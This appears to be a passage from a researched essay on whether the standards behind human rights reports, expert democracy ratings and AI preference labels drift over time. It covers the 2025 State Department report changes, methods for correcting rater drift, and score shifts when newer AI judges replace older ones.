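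The department treated countries differently. For 2023, it documented torture, arbitrary detention and deaths in custody in El Salvador, which had since begun to take in people deported from the United States. For 2024, it found "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses" there and used the same phrase for Hungary, another friendly government. But it wrote that conditions had worsened in the United Kingdom, citing antisemitic violence and limits on free expression, and CBS News noted similar assessments of Germany and France. Criticism of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia continued much as before, according to Global News.

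### The department's reasons and the critics' case

The department said it had "streamlined" the reports to make them more useful and accessible, and to follow the underlying law and the administration's executive orders more closely. Officials also told Fox News that they wanted to remove redundancy and return the focus to human rights abuses (Wallace, 2025, *State Dept defends human rights abuse report changes*). Some members of Congress praised the shorter text. A former assistant secretary of state for human rights gave it qualified praise in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. *The New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* calls the new reports "a creditable effort" and the older ones unbalanced, but faults the administration for its lack of interest in human rights policy.

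Critics answer that the law requires a "full and complete report" on internationally recognized human rights, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out fair trials. Human Rights Watch (2025) accused the administration of manipulating its account of abuses in certain countries, and argued that this weakens protection for asylum seekers, whose lawyers cite the reports in court.

The legal argument can explain why a section on elections disappeared from every country's report, but not why El Salvador's record on torture and detention, which the law does cover, looked so much better than a year earlier. The department also weakened the argument in November 2025, when it reportedly told embassies to cover, as "infringements," subjects that no statute mentions: the enforcement of diversity policies, the alleged facilitation of mass migration, and government funding for abortion drugs.

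According to Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department’s Restriction* (2026), reports emerged early that year that the department had also told staff not to use organizations or news outlets that promote transgender rights, racial justice or diversity programs as sources. While adding and dropping subjects changes the norm that monitors apply, excluding sources reduces what they know, which reverses the information effect that Clark and Sikkink described. The exclusion could also matter more for physical integrity rights than the headline changes do, because a local group that documents police torture may well also campaign on racial justice.

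The reports on 2025 were due on February 25, 2026. By early December they still did not seem to be public, so we can't see how diplomats carried out either instruction.

### How much a new president usually changes

New administrations have altered the reports before. *How Does the Trump Administration Think about Human Rights?* (Cordell, Clay, Fariss, Wood et al., 2018) compared all 195 country reports on 2016, Obama's last full year in office, with those on 2017, the first year of Donald Trump's first term. Reports became 14 percent shorter on average, and 92 percent of them lost words. Between 2008 and 2009, when Obama succeeded George W. Bush, reports had grown by 12 percent, but the change was not statistically significant.

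In 2017 every section shrank, but only two shrank significantly: the one on discrimination, societal abuses and trafficking, and the one on corruption. Words associated with women became a third less common. Cordell and colleagues argue that staff cuts alone would have shortened all sections about equally, so the pattern suggests a deliberate choice of which topics to cut. PTS coders read neither section, so the 2017 change probably had little effect on the PTS.

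Two transitions are a small baseline, but a 75 percent cut to one country's report is far outside the earlier averages, and the 2025 edition dropped sections that the first Trump administration had kept. *Changing Standards or Political Whim?*, a 2020 article by Cordell and the same colleagues, also examines how the reports' content changes after a new president takes office.

### What a coder would notice

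PTS coders read only the section on physical integrity, so most of the department's cuts could leave scores unchanged. The harsher language about Britain shouldn't affect its score either, since most of it concerns speech.

Some of the cuts do affect rights that the PTS measures. WBHM's *The State Department is changing its mind*, which carried NPR's account of the memo, reported that the department would stop criticizing governments for holding political prisoners without due process. Limiting the number of cases also matters, because if an editor keeps only one beating out of ten, it looks like an isolated incident to the coder.

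Zhu and Van Schaack estimate that words indicating frequency, such as "systematic" and "widespread", also appear 70 to 80 percent less often than in the previous year's reports. They used ChatGPT to compare a handful of countries. It produced some false quotations, and they checked its results against the originals. The figure is therefore rough, and a plain word count across all 198 reports would be better. The drop may also only reflect the reports' shorter length, since a text that loses three-quarters of its words will lose about three-quarters of its adjectives. Even so, a coder who needs a particular adjective in the passage on torture is less likely to find it.

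In its report on Israel for 2023, the department cited human rights organizations' concerns about "systemic torture" of Palestinian detainees. The report for 2024 devoted two sentences to violence against detainees. It stated that at least 43 Palestinians had died in custody, and that the government acknowledged violent interrogation methods but gave no figures on their use. A coder can still score the deaths and violent interrogations, but has much less information for judging how common the violence was.

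### What the scores did

In the September 2025 PTS release, the share of State Department reports at Level 1, the best score, was 29.6 percent for 2022 and 32.8 percent for 2024. Those two figures alone seem to show the effect, but the 2023 data in the Political Terror Scale's *2024 PTS Release* (2024) change that interpretation. The averages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Monitor | Level 1, 2022 | Level 1, 2023 | Level 1, 2024 | Average score, 2022 / 2023 / 2024 |
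|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 58 of 196 (29.6%) | 63 of 194 (32.5%) | 65 of 198 (32.8%) | 2.46 / 2.40 / 2.36 |
| Amnesty | 34 of 157 (21.7%) | 30 of 154 (19.5%) | 32 of 153 (20.9%) | 2.68 / 2.67 / 2.65 |
| Human Rights Watch | 9 of 103 (8.7%) | 11 of 105 (10.5%) | 7 of 104 (6.7%) | 3.13 / 3.15 / 3.16 |

Nearly all of the rise came with the reports on 2023, which the Biden administration published before the order. The remaining 0.3 of a percentage point may reflect a change in coverage, because the latest release of the Political Terror Scale added a State Department score for Niue, a Pacific island state with fewer than 2,000 people. If Niue scored 1, as seems likely, leaving it out puts 64 of 197 at Level 1, or 32.5 percent, the same share as the year before. The number of State Department reports at Level 5 fell from 18 to 13 over the two years, and had already reached 14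 in the reports on 2023.

The order did not produce a visible jump in the overall scores. That is mildly surprising given the scale of the cuts, and it counts against any claim that the new reports have already ruined the PTS. But the totals are a poor test, because the State Department covers 45 more countries than Amnesty and actual conditions changed between the two years. If repression worsened in 2024, softer reporting could have hidden it. Harsher reports on some countries could also have offset milder ones on others, and a country already at Level 1 could not get a milder score however mild its report became.

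### The same countries, before and after

A better test follows individual countries through two monitors at once. For every country *i* that both the State Department and Amnesty covered in 2023 and 2024, take

D_i = (S_i,2024 − S_i,2023) − (A_i,2024 − A_i,2023)

where *S* is the PTS score from the State Department's report and *A* the score from Amnesty's. Suppose a country had a 4 from both monitors for 2023, then a 3 from the State Department and a 4 from Amnesty for 2024. Its D is −1, meaning that the State Department became a level milder relative to Amnesty. If conditions really improved and both monitors noticed, both scores fall and D is 0. A lasting difference between the two monitors cancels as well.

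The average of D shows whether the State Department became milder overall. Its spread shows whether the department became milder toward some countries and harsher toward others, which is closer to what critics allege. Researchers should calculate both for earlier pairs of years too, because monitors' scores diverge a little every year even when nobody has ordered a change. They could also check whether D is lower for governments that the administration was courting.

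The country scores are free to download, and the test should be reasonably sensitive. If D typically varies by about 0.7 of a level, which is only a guess, the average over 150 countries has a standard error of about 0.06. Researchers would then have a good chance of detecting an overall shift of 0.16 of a level or more. More lenient scoring of five or six favored governments would barely move that average, so those countries need to be checked separately.

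The comparison assumes that Amnesty did not change its own standard in response to the State Department's change. This is fairly safe for the reports on 2024, because Amnesty published in April 2025, four months before the State Department, but it will be less safe for later reports. In 2018 Cordell and colleagues were already urging other human rights groups to work more on the subjects the department had neglected. If Amnesty does so and its scores become harsher, D will overstate how lenient the State Department has become.

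The unpublished drafts would provide an even cleaner test, because they describe the same countries in the same year and their differences from the published versions come from the editing. If the drafts ever became public, coders could score both versions without knowing which was which. The difference in scores would measure the effect of the editing directly, without relying on Amnesty's reports or on assumptions about what governments did in 2024.

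### A sudden break in a model built for drift

The cut points in Fariss's model can jump in a single year, so a sudden change in the standard is not the model's main difficulty. If the State Department became equally lenient toward every country in 2024, the model would probably attribute most of the shift to the standard, which would be correct.

It would handle an uneven change much worse, because all countries in a given year share the same cut points. Suppose the department's reports on 20 of 200 countries yield scores one level too mild, and its reports on 10 others yield scores one level too harsh. The average score is then 0.05 of a level too mild. Making every score 0.05 of a level harsher corrects the average, but it leaves the 20 favored countries 0.95 of a level too mild, the 10 disfavored ones 1.05 levels too harsh, and the other 170, whose scores were right, 0.05 of a level too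 harsh.

Other sources should correct the estimates for the favored countries, but the indicators' shared sources limit that correction. If CIRIGHTS still follows CIRI's practice, anyone who added its 2024 scores to the model would have five indicators that rely wholly or mainly on the State Department, against one PTS score from Amnesty. If one edited report raised El Salvador's scores on all five, its estimated conduct would improve too. Newer versions of the model that allow for abrupt changes in conduct, such as the one that Binding tested, could be more prone to this error because their estimates more readily show a country's police reforming within a year.

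A simple fix is to treat the State Department's reports from 2024 onward as a new indicator with its own cut points and slope. It needs a separate slope because a monitor that judges friends and rivals differently is a less reliable guide to conduct, and changing the cut points alone can't account for that. Sources that the order did not affect, such as Amnesty's reports or surveys of country experts, would be used to place the new indicator on the scale.

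Records of mass killing are too sparse to detect a change in one year's reports. A second monitor is far more useful. It was of limited help with the earlier drift because Amnesty and the State Department seem to have become stricter together, but an order that binds only one of them leaves the other as a point of comparison. Similarly, a developer that revises its labeling guidelines can keep some labelers on the old ones for comparison.

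## How do other fields detect and correct drifting raters?

The State Department's 2025 change had a date, a written order and a second monitor for comparison. Raters usually drift without any of these, often without noticing. Psychologists have shifted people's standards within a single laboratory session. The people who run exams, democracy indices and human rights surveys have developed ways to correct for differences between raters, but most of these methods are better at distinguishing strict raters from lenient ones than at detecting that all raters have become stricter.

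### When blue dots become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colors ran from very purple to very blue, and at first half the dots came from the blue end. That share stayed the same for some students, but for the others it fell in steps from the 201st dot and was down to 6 percent by the 351st. The first group judged each color the same way at the end as at the start. The second group began to call some dots blue that they would have rejected earlier, mostly in the middle of the range.

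Students' concept of blue expanded even when the experimenters told them that blue dots would become rarer. It expanded about as much after a sudden drop in blue dots as after a gradual one, and it shrank when blue dots became more common. Each of these three experiments had between 22 and 39 participants.

In a larger experiment with 91 students, Levari and colleagues asked one group to give the same answer whenever a dot came up again. They asked another group to do the same and promised a $10 bonus to the five most consistent participants. They measured the shift with a regression coefficient that compares each group with students who saw a stable mix. It was 22 for students with no special instructions, 28 for those told to be consistent, and 15 for those also offered the bonus. The bonus reduced the shift but didn't eliminate it, while the instruction alone, if anything, increased it.

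The effect also appeared in judgments closer to those of a human rights monitor. As threatening faces became rarer, 48 students began to judge milder faces as threatening. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. One borderline proposal was to tell people that a plant relieves itching and give it to them, when it actually causes itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 percent, the students rejected more of the borderline ones.

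This resembles Fariss's argument that monitors classify more acts as abuse once the worst abuses end. But the students had no written definition of "blue" or "unethical", while PTS coders have fixed rules and monitors have mandates and legal definitions. A shift over a few hundred dots also doesn't show what happens to an organization over thirty years.

For now, rarity is a good reason to check for drift, but it doesn't reliably predict the direction of the shift either. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that a large body of research, mostly on visual search, found the opposite shift, with people missing more targets when targets are rare and becoming less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Independent replication would help, and FORRT, a group that promotes open research, is seeking collaborators to repeat the experiments in its listing *Prevalence-induced concept change*.

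### Old exam scripts

Levari and colleagues could detect the shift because a computer had set the colors and the same ones kept recurring. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) describes a similar check that exam boards use. When a question returns in a later year, markers rescore a selection of the earlier answers. If the markers' standards have drifted, the board may have to treat the question as new or drop it from the comparison.

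The choice of which answers to rescore can make standards seem to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose any two markers agree on a pass or fail 80 percent of the time, and this has not changed. If the board rescores 50 passes and 50 fails, about 10 answers move each way. If it rescores 90 passes and 10 fails, about 18 passes become fails and only 2 fails become passes, so the new markers look much stricter. Comparing the new scores with second markers' scores from the original year would reveal the mistake. In simulations by Donoghue and Sgammato, only methods that make this comparison worked properly.

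To find out which markers are strict, exam boards use many-facet Rasch models. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, describes them as extensions of a basic model with two ingredients, examinees and questions, to which they add others such as raters. One version in Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, also includes time. It implies that

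log(P_k / P_k−1) = 1.7(θ_j − β_i − β_r − β_t − d_k)

where P_k is the probability of score *k*, θ_j is the examinee's ability, β_i the difficulty of the question, β_r the severity of the rater, β_t the average severity of all raters in period *t*, and d_k the difficulty of moving up from score *k* − 1 to *k*. If an answer has even odds of the higher of two adjacent scores, a rater who is 0.5 more severe cuts its chance, between those two scores, from 50 to 30 percent.

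This version assumes that all raters drift by the same amount. Other versions replace β_r and β_t with β_rt, a separate severity for each rater in each period. Uto extends this approach by centering each rater's severity on its value in the previous period, much as Fariss does with his cut points, and by estimating how far each rater's severity tends to move.

The term for average severity has the same identification problem as Fariss's model. If each examinee appears in only one period, adding the same constant to β_t and to the ability of every examinee in that period leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. Exam boards can get around this by handing out scripts at random over a week of marking. Friday's scripts should then be about as good as Monday's, so a fall in scores suggests that the markers have become harsher. Political scientists cannot use this method because they cannot assign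 countries to decades at random.

Drift in professional scoring can be very small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports slightly stricter scoring of short answers in English and mixed changes for essays. The total effect was less than one point on scales that span hundreds of points. The company's business is scoring tests, so it has an interest in that result. Still, a small drift is believable because exam markers judge a complete answer against a detailed guide.

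### One invented country, two raters

Raters who know different countries may have no cases in common. Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases, give them shared cases to rate. Suppose Marta and Ivo each score their own country for freedom from torture, from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. Marta gives hers a 4 and Ivo gives his a 6. They also rate the same vignette about an invented country, which Marta gives a 3 and Ivo gives a 7.

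Marta and Ivo read the same vignette, so the 4-point gap between their scores comes from how they use the scale. The average score for the vignette is 5, which makes Marta 2 points stricter than average and Ivo 2 points more lenient. After correction, Marta's country scores 6 and Ivo's scores 4, which reverses the countries' ranking.

A single vignette can show only that a rater's scores are too high or too low overall. Researchers need at least two to find out whether the rater also scores all countries too close to the middle of the scale. More would help, because a rater could have misread one.

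### Personal cut points at V-Dem

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based in Gothenburg, uses this idea on a large scale. It has more than 4,200 experts, and typically about five of them rate a country on each question, such as how far it was free from political killings in a given year. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, write the probability that expert *r* gives a country score *k* as

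F(γ_r,k − β_r z) − F(γ_r,k−1 − β_r z)

where *z* is the country's true level in that year and F is an S-shaped curve. The form is the same as in Fariss's model, but the cut points γ belong to an expert instead of a year. Two experts who agree about the facts can therefore give different scores. The slope β_r measures how reliable the expert is, and the model gives unreliable experts less weight.

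Experts who rate only one country can't be compared directly with experts who rate another, so V-Dem links them in three ways. Some experts rate a second country over a long period. Others rate several additional countries for one year, usually 2012. Since 2016, V-Dem has also included vignettes in every round of its survey, and response rates among returning experts have often approached 80 percent. Where the links are too sparse, the model uses the average of the experts' raw scores, which assumes that they all use the scale in the same way. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

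V-Dem also has evidence that experts' standards depend on the period they study. Its historical experts score the years before 1900, but both they and other experts score 1900 to 1920. Many of the historical experts gave those shared years better scores than the other experts did, probably because they were used to the harsher politics of the nineteenth century. This is what we would expect from Levari's experiments, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

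Experts who joined later caused a similar problem. Most of the original experts had scored their country from 1900 to 2012, while newcomers usually started in 2005. V-Dem now asks newcomers to score 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, to remind them of the full range. Pemstein and colleagues report that this brought newcomers' scores closer to those of the original experts. For historical experts and earlier newcomers, the model's starting assumptions include an adjustment equal to the average gap in the years that both groups scored.

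When one person scores a whole century at one time, the early scores can't reflect the standards of an earlier generation of coders, but that person has to judge the past from the present. Weidmann (2023), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, studies how availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, influences the coding of earlier periods. *Hindsight bias in expert surveys* raises the related concern that experts who have lived through a democratic crisis may overstate how well they foresaw it. After a coup, an expert might score the preceding years more harshly than before without having learned anything new about them. The annual human rights reports avoid this problem because the people writing them don't know what will happen next.

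### Asking the people who do the monitoring

The Human Rights Measurement Initiative (HRMI) avoids using published reports. In *Using practitioner surveys to measure human rights*, Clay, Bakker and colleagues (2020) argue that monitors know more than they publish, because their resources are limited and they have reputations to protect. HRMI therefore surveys human rights workers, lawyers and journalists who follow a country closely. It excludes academics, who may rely on the same published reports. Of the 771 people it invited in 2019, 215 completed the survey, with 6 to 19 respondents for each of 19 countries.

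Respondents rate how often state agents committed each type of abuse, from 0 for "never" to 10 for "constantly", and do the same for three hypothetical countries. The model then treats each answer, after reversing the scale so that higher means better, as

Y_ij = α_i + β_i θ_j + error

where θ_j is the true level in country *j*, α_i is respondent *i*'s tendency to score high or low, and β_i is how far apart that person places good and bad countries. HRMI drops some answers from people who put the hypothetical countries in the wrong order.

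Vignettes can also reveal a disagreement that the raw scores understate. In an example from the article, two respondents give the same country a 5 and a 3. The first gave the three hypothetical countries 1, 5 and 7, so the real country is level with the middle one. The second gave them 5, 7 and 8, so the real country falls below all three.

In HRMI's data on torture, α and β generally varied more among respondents for the same country than between countries, which suggests that how severely respondents rate depends more on the person than on the country. HRMI's torture scores correlated fairly well with V-Dem's. Its killing scores correlated only moderately, mostly because Brazil, Mexico and the United States scored worse on HRMI than on V-Dem. HRMI counts police killings of criminal suspects, whereas V-Dem counts only killings meant to eliminate political opponents.

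Clay and colleagues are wary of asking people to score the distant past, so HRMI's survey only covers the years since HRMI began and doesn't include the 1980s.

### When everyone becomes stricter together

Suppose Marta and Ivo rate their countries and the same vignette again a year later. Nothing has changed in either country, but both raters have become one point stricter.

| | Marta | Ivo |
|---|---|---|
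| Score for the vignette | 3, then 2 | 7, then 6 |
| Raw score for own country | 4, then 3 | 6, then 5 |
| Corrected, using each year's average for the vignette | 6, then 5 | 4, then 3 |
| Corrected, holding the vignette at 5 | 6, then 6 | 4, then 4 |

The gap between Marta and Ivo is still 4 points. If researchers compare each of them with that year's average, they fully correct the difference between the two raters but still report that both countries got worse. To detect the shared drift, they must use the same vignette in both years and assume that it deserves the same score each time. The vignette is then an anchor, like mass killings in Fariss's model, but a better one because its facts can't change.

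The remedies differ in much the same way:

| Remedy | Finds strict and lenient raters | Finds drift shared by all raters |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring old material | Only if several raters score the same items | Yes |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Yes, if raters share scripts or get them at random | Only if the material is comparable across periods |
| V-Dem's personal cut points | Yes | No, because an expert's cut points do not vary by year |
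| HRMI's model for a single year | Yes | No |
| Unchanged vignettes, repeated over time | Yes | Yes, if researchers hold their values fixed |

V-Dem's adjustments for new and historical experts correct drift between groups, but they need another group as a reference. If all experts had become stricter since 2015, the model would treat the change in their ratings as a change in the countries.

None of these remedies can detect a change in the information raters see, and neither could the rescoring of PTS reports. Similarly, an expert who reads more alarming news than before may apply the same standard to a different picture of the country.

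### Is democracy declining, or are the experts getting gloomier?

V-Dem and Freedom House have reported a worldwide decline in democracy. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, questioned this because most of the evidence depends on expert judgment. They collected indicators that need less judgment, such as how incumbents perform in elections and how many journalists are killed, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that coders may have become biased toward seeing decline, or that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that only an expert would notice. They could not rule out a major decline through such methods, but argued that the existing evidence did not justify claiming one.

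The dispute resembles the one over human rights. Fariss thinks a stricter standard hid an improvement in human rights, while Little and Meng suspect that one may have created the appearance of a decline in democracy. In both cases, critics can object that the supposedly stable indicator measures something else. For example, a president's winning margin may stay the same after he takes over the courts and the television stations.

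Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that they had tested for systematic pessimism in several ways and found no evidence of it. One test compared older releases of the data with a newer one to see whether experts kept revising their scores downward. Another checked whether experts disagreed more on questions that leave more to judgment. They also argued that "objective" indicators contain hidden judgments, since somebody has to decide what counts as an election or an attack on a journalist.

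These tests can catch some kinds of bias but would miss the most worrying one. If experts judged 2022 by a stricter standard but left their 2012 scores unchanged, there would be no revisions to find. And, as with the PTS coders, agreement among experts can't reveal a shift they all share.

Freedom House also defended its coders. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia 2024) disputed the suggestion that alarm in the American media was influencing them. But some V-Dem researchers reached a conclusion closer to Little and Meng's. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Daniel Weitzel and colleagues mapped observable facts onto expert scores and found no change in the world average or, at most, a modest decline. Freedom House's scores in particular did not match the recent pattern in the observable facts. Like Little and Meng's method, this one can't detect harm that leaves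 the observable facts unchanged. By the end of the exchange, Little and Meng (2024) wrote in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* that everyone at least agreed some countries were backsliding.

The most direct follow-up, *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, August 2025), surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those active in 2024. Of these, 88 percent thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country, but that could be because people generalize from the country they know best.

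To test for cause and effect, Marquardt and colleagues asked a random half of the experts about global democracy first and the other half about their own country first. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower means more decline, the group asked about global democracy first rated its own country's trend at 0.31, and the other group rated its own at 0.35. The difference could easily be chance (95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.02). The survey also asked about trends in local restaurant quality, and there the experts asked about global democracy first were more pessimistic by 0.08, a statistically significant effect.

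The experiment does not fully support Marquardt and colleagues' conclusion that experts can keep their knowledge of a country separate from their general mood. The effects on answers about democracy and about restaurants are too close, given the margins of error, to show that experts treat the two subjects differently. Changing the question order is also a very mild nudge for people who have been reading about democratic decline for ten years.

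Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' views with how each had scored their own country in 2012 and 2023. The experts' impressions of their own country predicted the change in scores better than their impressions of the world did. For indicators of liberal democracy, the most optimistic view of the past global trend was associated with a change in scores 0.09 higher than the most pessimistic view, on a scale from −1 to 1. They call this difference small, and it is small relative to the scale.

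But the decline is small too. Among these experts, the average change in the same indicators was −0.03. Their average view of the global trend was 0.18, where 0.5 would be neutral. If the correlation were entirely causal, making them neutral would raise the average change by (0.5 − 0.18) × 0.09, or about 0.03, which would cancel the decline. The correlation is almost certainly not all causal, since experts whose countries really declined have good reason to be gloomy about the world. Even so, Little and Meng's suspicion is more plausible than the word "small" implies.

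The dispute has also reached philosophy, where Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, separates three aspects of objectivity that bear on it. A practical test would compare the same experts' ratings of the same vignettes in 2016 and in the latest round. If the ratings fell, the experts' standard became stricter, whatever happened in the world. If they did not, pessimism could still have affected what experts believe about their own countries, because a vignette supplies the facts that experts otherwise have to find for themselves.

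## Do the standards behind AI preference labels drift?

Repeating old vignettes would show whether V-Dem's experts had changed their standard. AI developers can run a similar test by storing a chatbot's answers and collecting new labels for them years later, but hardly anyone has done this with human labelers. The good measurements are of AI judges, the models that many developers now use as labelers. They track what happens to scores when a new version of a judge replaces an old one.

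### Revised instructions

The most obvious way to change a standard is to rewrite it, as the State Department did in 2025. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, in May 2024, and announced a major revision in February 2025 in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Its *Model Release Notes* list four more revisions up to August 2026, and Releasebot, a site that collects such notices, lists another from October 29, 2026 in *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. That makes six revisions in under two years, whereas the PTS has kept its coding rules since the early 1980s.

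A revision can reverse a label. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on users' ties to other people, which discourages language that could deepen isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have stopped returning friends' calls because it understands them better. In answer A, the chatbot writes that it loves these talks and will always be there. Answer B is just as kind but asks whether there is one friend the user would like to call back. A labeler could reasonably have picked A as the warmer answer in September 2025, but B is clearly the right choice under the revised text.

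Anthropic changed both the form and the content of its instructions. The 2023 constitution for its AI model, Claude, was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Fortune (2026). The January 2026 version is a detailed account of what Claude is and how it should behave. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that Anthropic uses it directly in training, including to rank responses. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the text as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. Broad standards leave more to whoever applies them, so a new AI judge could read the constitution differently even if the text had not changed.

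Grading rules for safety tests change too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 introduced new tests on covert influence campaigns. Graders now count partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model stops before finishing the job. A model that writes life stories for ten fake citizens and then refuses to plan their posts would fail under this rule, but it would pass under one that counts only completed requests.

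OpenAI had moved somewhat the other way in September 2025, when it adopted "safe completion", under which a model should give the harmless part of an answer where it can instead of refusing outright. So not all the written standards are getting stricter, and the same company could tighten its rules for some requests while relaxing them for others.

None of these notices includes the number of labels that changed. The best measurement comes from a small side experiment in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that trained language models on Polish texts from before 1918. Five AI judges decided whether 301 passages generated by such models were prejudiced. The researchers then amended the criterion so that a passage no longer counted as "unclear" just because it broke off early. They ran all five judges again, four with the amended criterion and one with the original.

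The four judges' "unclear" verdicts fell from 101 to 27, out of about 1,200, while the fifth judge's rose from 3 to 9. But no judge's rate of "prejudiced" verdicts moved by more than 1.7 percentage points. The judges differed far more from one another, with rates from 6 to 40 percent. The amendment had the narrow effect its writers intended and little else, which is reassuring about small edits, but a rewrite as large as Anthropic's could have quite different effects.

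### Human labelers

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to testing whether labelers drift. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human preference labels. The researchers searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once, on scales of about 100 points.

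In the first dataset, PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies. Of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person, 136 (20 percent) differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36 percent of similar pairs differed by 15 points or more, but this overstates the inconsistency because they expected different ratings for four of the seven pairs. For the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29 percent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

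These large differences aren't evidence of drift, because Ghafouri and colleagues measured how far the ratings moved, not whether later ones were harsher. Someone who rates a greeting 10, 50 and 100 probably has no view about it.

Their data also suggest how a change in the labeler pool could be mistaken for drift. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6 percent of the requests. If a developer started screening for consistency, and the consistent group grew from half of its labelers to three-quarters, the average rating would rise by about 3 points (0.25 × 13) even though no labeler had changed their mind. Part of the 13-point gap may come from the scale's upper limit, since a rater who gives nearly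 everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

A result in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looks more like drift. Several annotators labeled the sentiment of each tweet, sometimes days apart. When all the labels for a tweet came within a minute, agreement was almost perfect (κ = 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). For the 2,148 tweets whose labels were more than a day apart, agreement fell to 0.65. A shift in a shared standard would produce this pattern, because annotators who labeled the same tweet at different times would be applying different versions of the standard. However, annotators spread their work over more days in the later batches, when they were under academic pressure, so they may have been less careful. Agreement of 0.98 is also suspiciously high, and some annotators may have been working side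 by side.

Other evidence suggests that annotators' standards are stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point on a five-point scale. That rules out large swings, but a one-point shift in one direction would still be a large drift.

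*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) used a more suitable design, in which people labeled the same texts before and after their main task. It studied techniques of social influence, not AI outputs, and it treats annotation as a way of gaining competence. People who label AI outputs may gain competence too, so a second label may differ from the first because the labeler has learned to spot a mistake that was there all along.

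Most preference data can't settle whether the standards behind the labels drift. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the more widely used datasets rarely have the same person rate the same output twice.

### Criteria that people discover as they go

People may also revise their criteria within a single sitting. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues had people grade a model's outputs using a tool that proposed criteria. The participants changed their criteria as they saw more outputs, which the researchers called "criteria drift." Teachers do much the same when they adjust a marking scheme after reading the first few essays. The study left open whether the criteria would have settled if people had graded for an hour or two.

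This differs slightly from what critics suspect of human rights monitors, because the participants often had no settled standard to depart from. A person who realizes after 20 answers that long lists are annoying is forming a standard for lists for the first time. But if nobody relabels the first 20 answers, the data will look as though an existing standard had changed.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people likewise added criteria after seeing outputs, mostly about formatting and readability. The study raises the question of whether this was genuine drift or a reaction to those particular outputs. Researchers could find out by showing two groups different outputs first and then having both grade the same final set. By August 2026, tool builders took it for granted that people revise their criteria as they see outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune,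 a scoring tool that helps users build rules from the outputs instead of asking for criteria in advance. This research describes well how people revise their criteria, but it provides much less information about how many preference labels change as a result.

### A new judge, the same material

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran the kind of test that is missing for people. Twelve AI judges each scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The twelve included five pairings of an older and a newer model from the same company:

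| Old judge and its replacement | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | Unclear |

All five shifts are larger than chance would produce. Randomness in the judges' answers doesn't explain them either, since minimizing it moved average scores by no more than 9 points. Agreement with the human markers rose when the new judge was more lenient, probably because nearly all the judges were already harsher than the markers.

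The small shift among PTS coders between 2006 and 2016 was about 3 percent of their scale's range. Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered scores by 13 percent of the range. If a school had made that switch between two years, its pupils' writing would have appeared to get much worse.

Judges are commonly chosen by how well their scores correlate with human scores, which would miss this because correlation ignores a shift that affects every essay equally. The correlations for all twelve judges lay between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. The provider also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 midway through the study, so Sunkavalli could no longer use it to score anything new.

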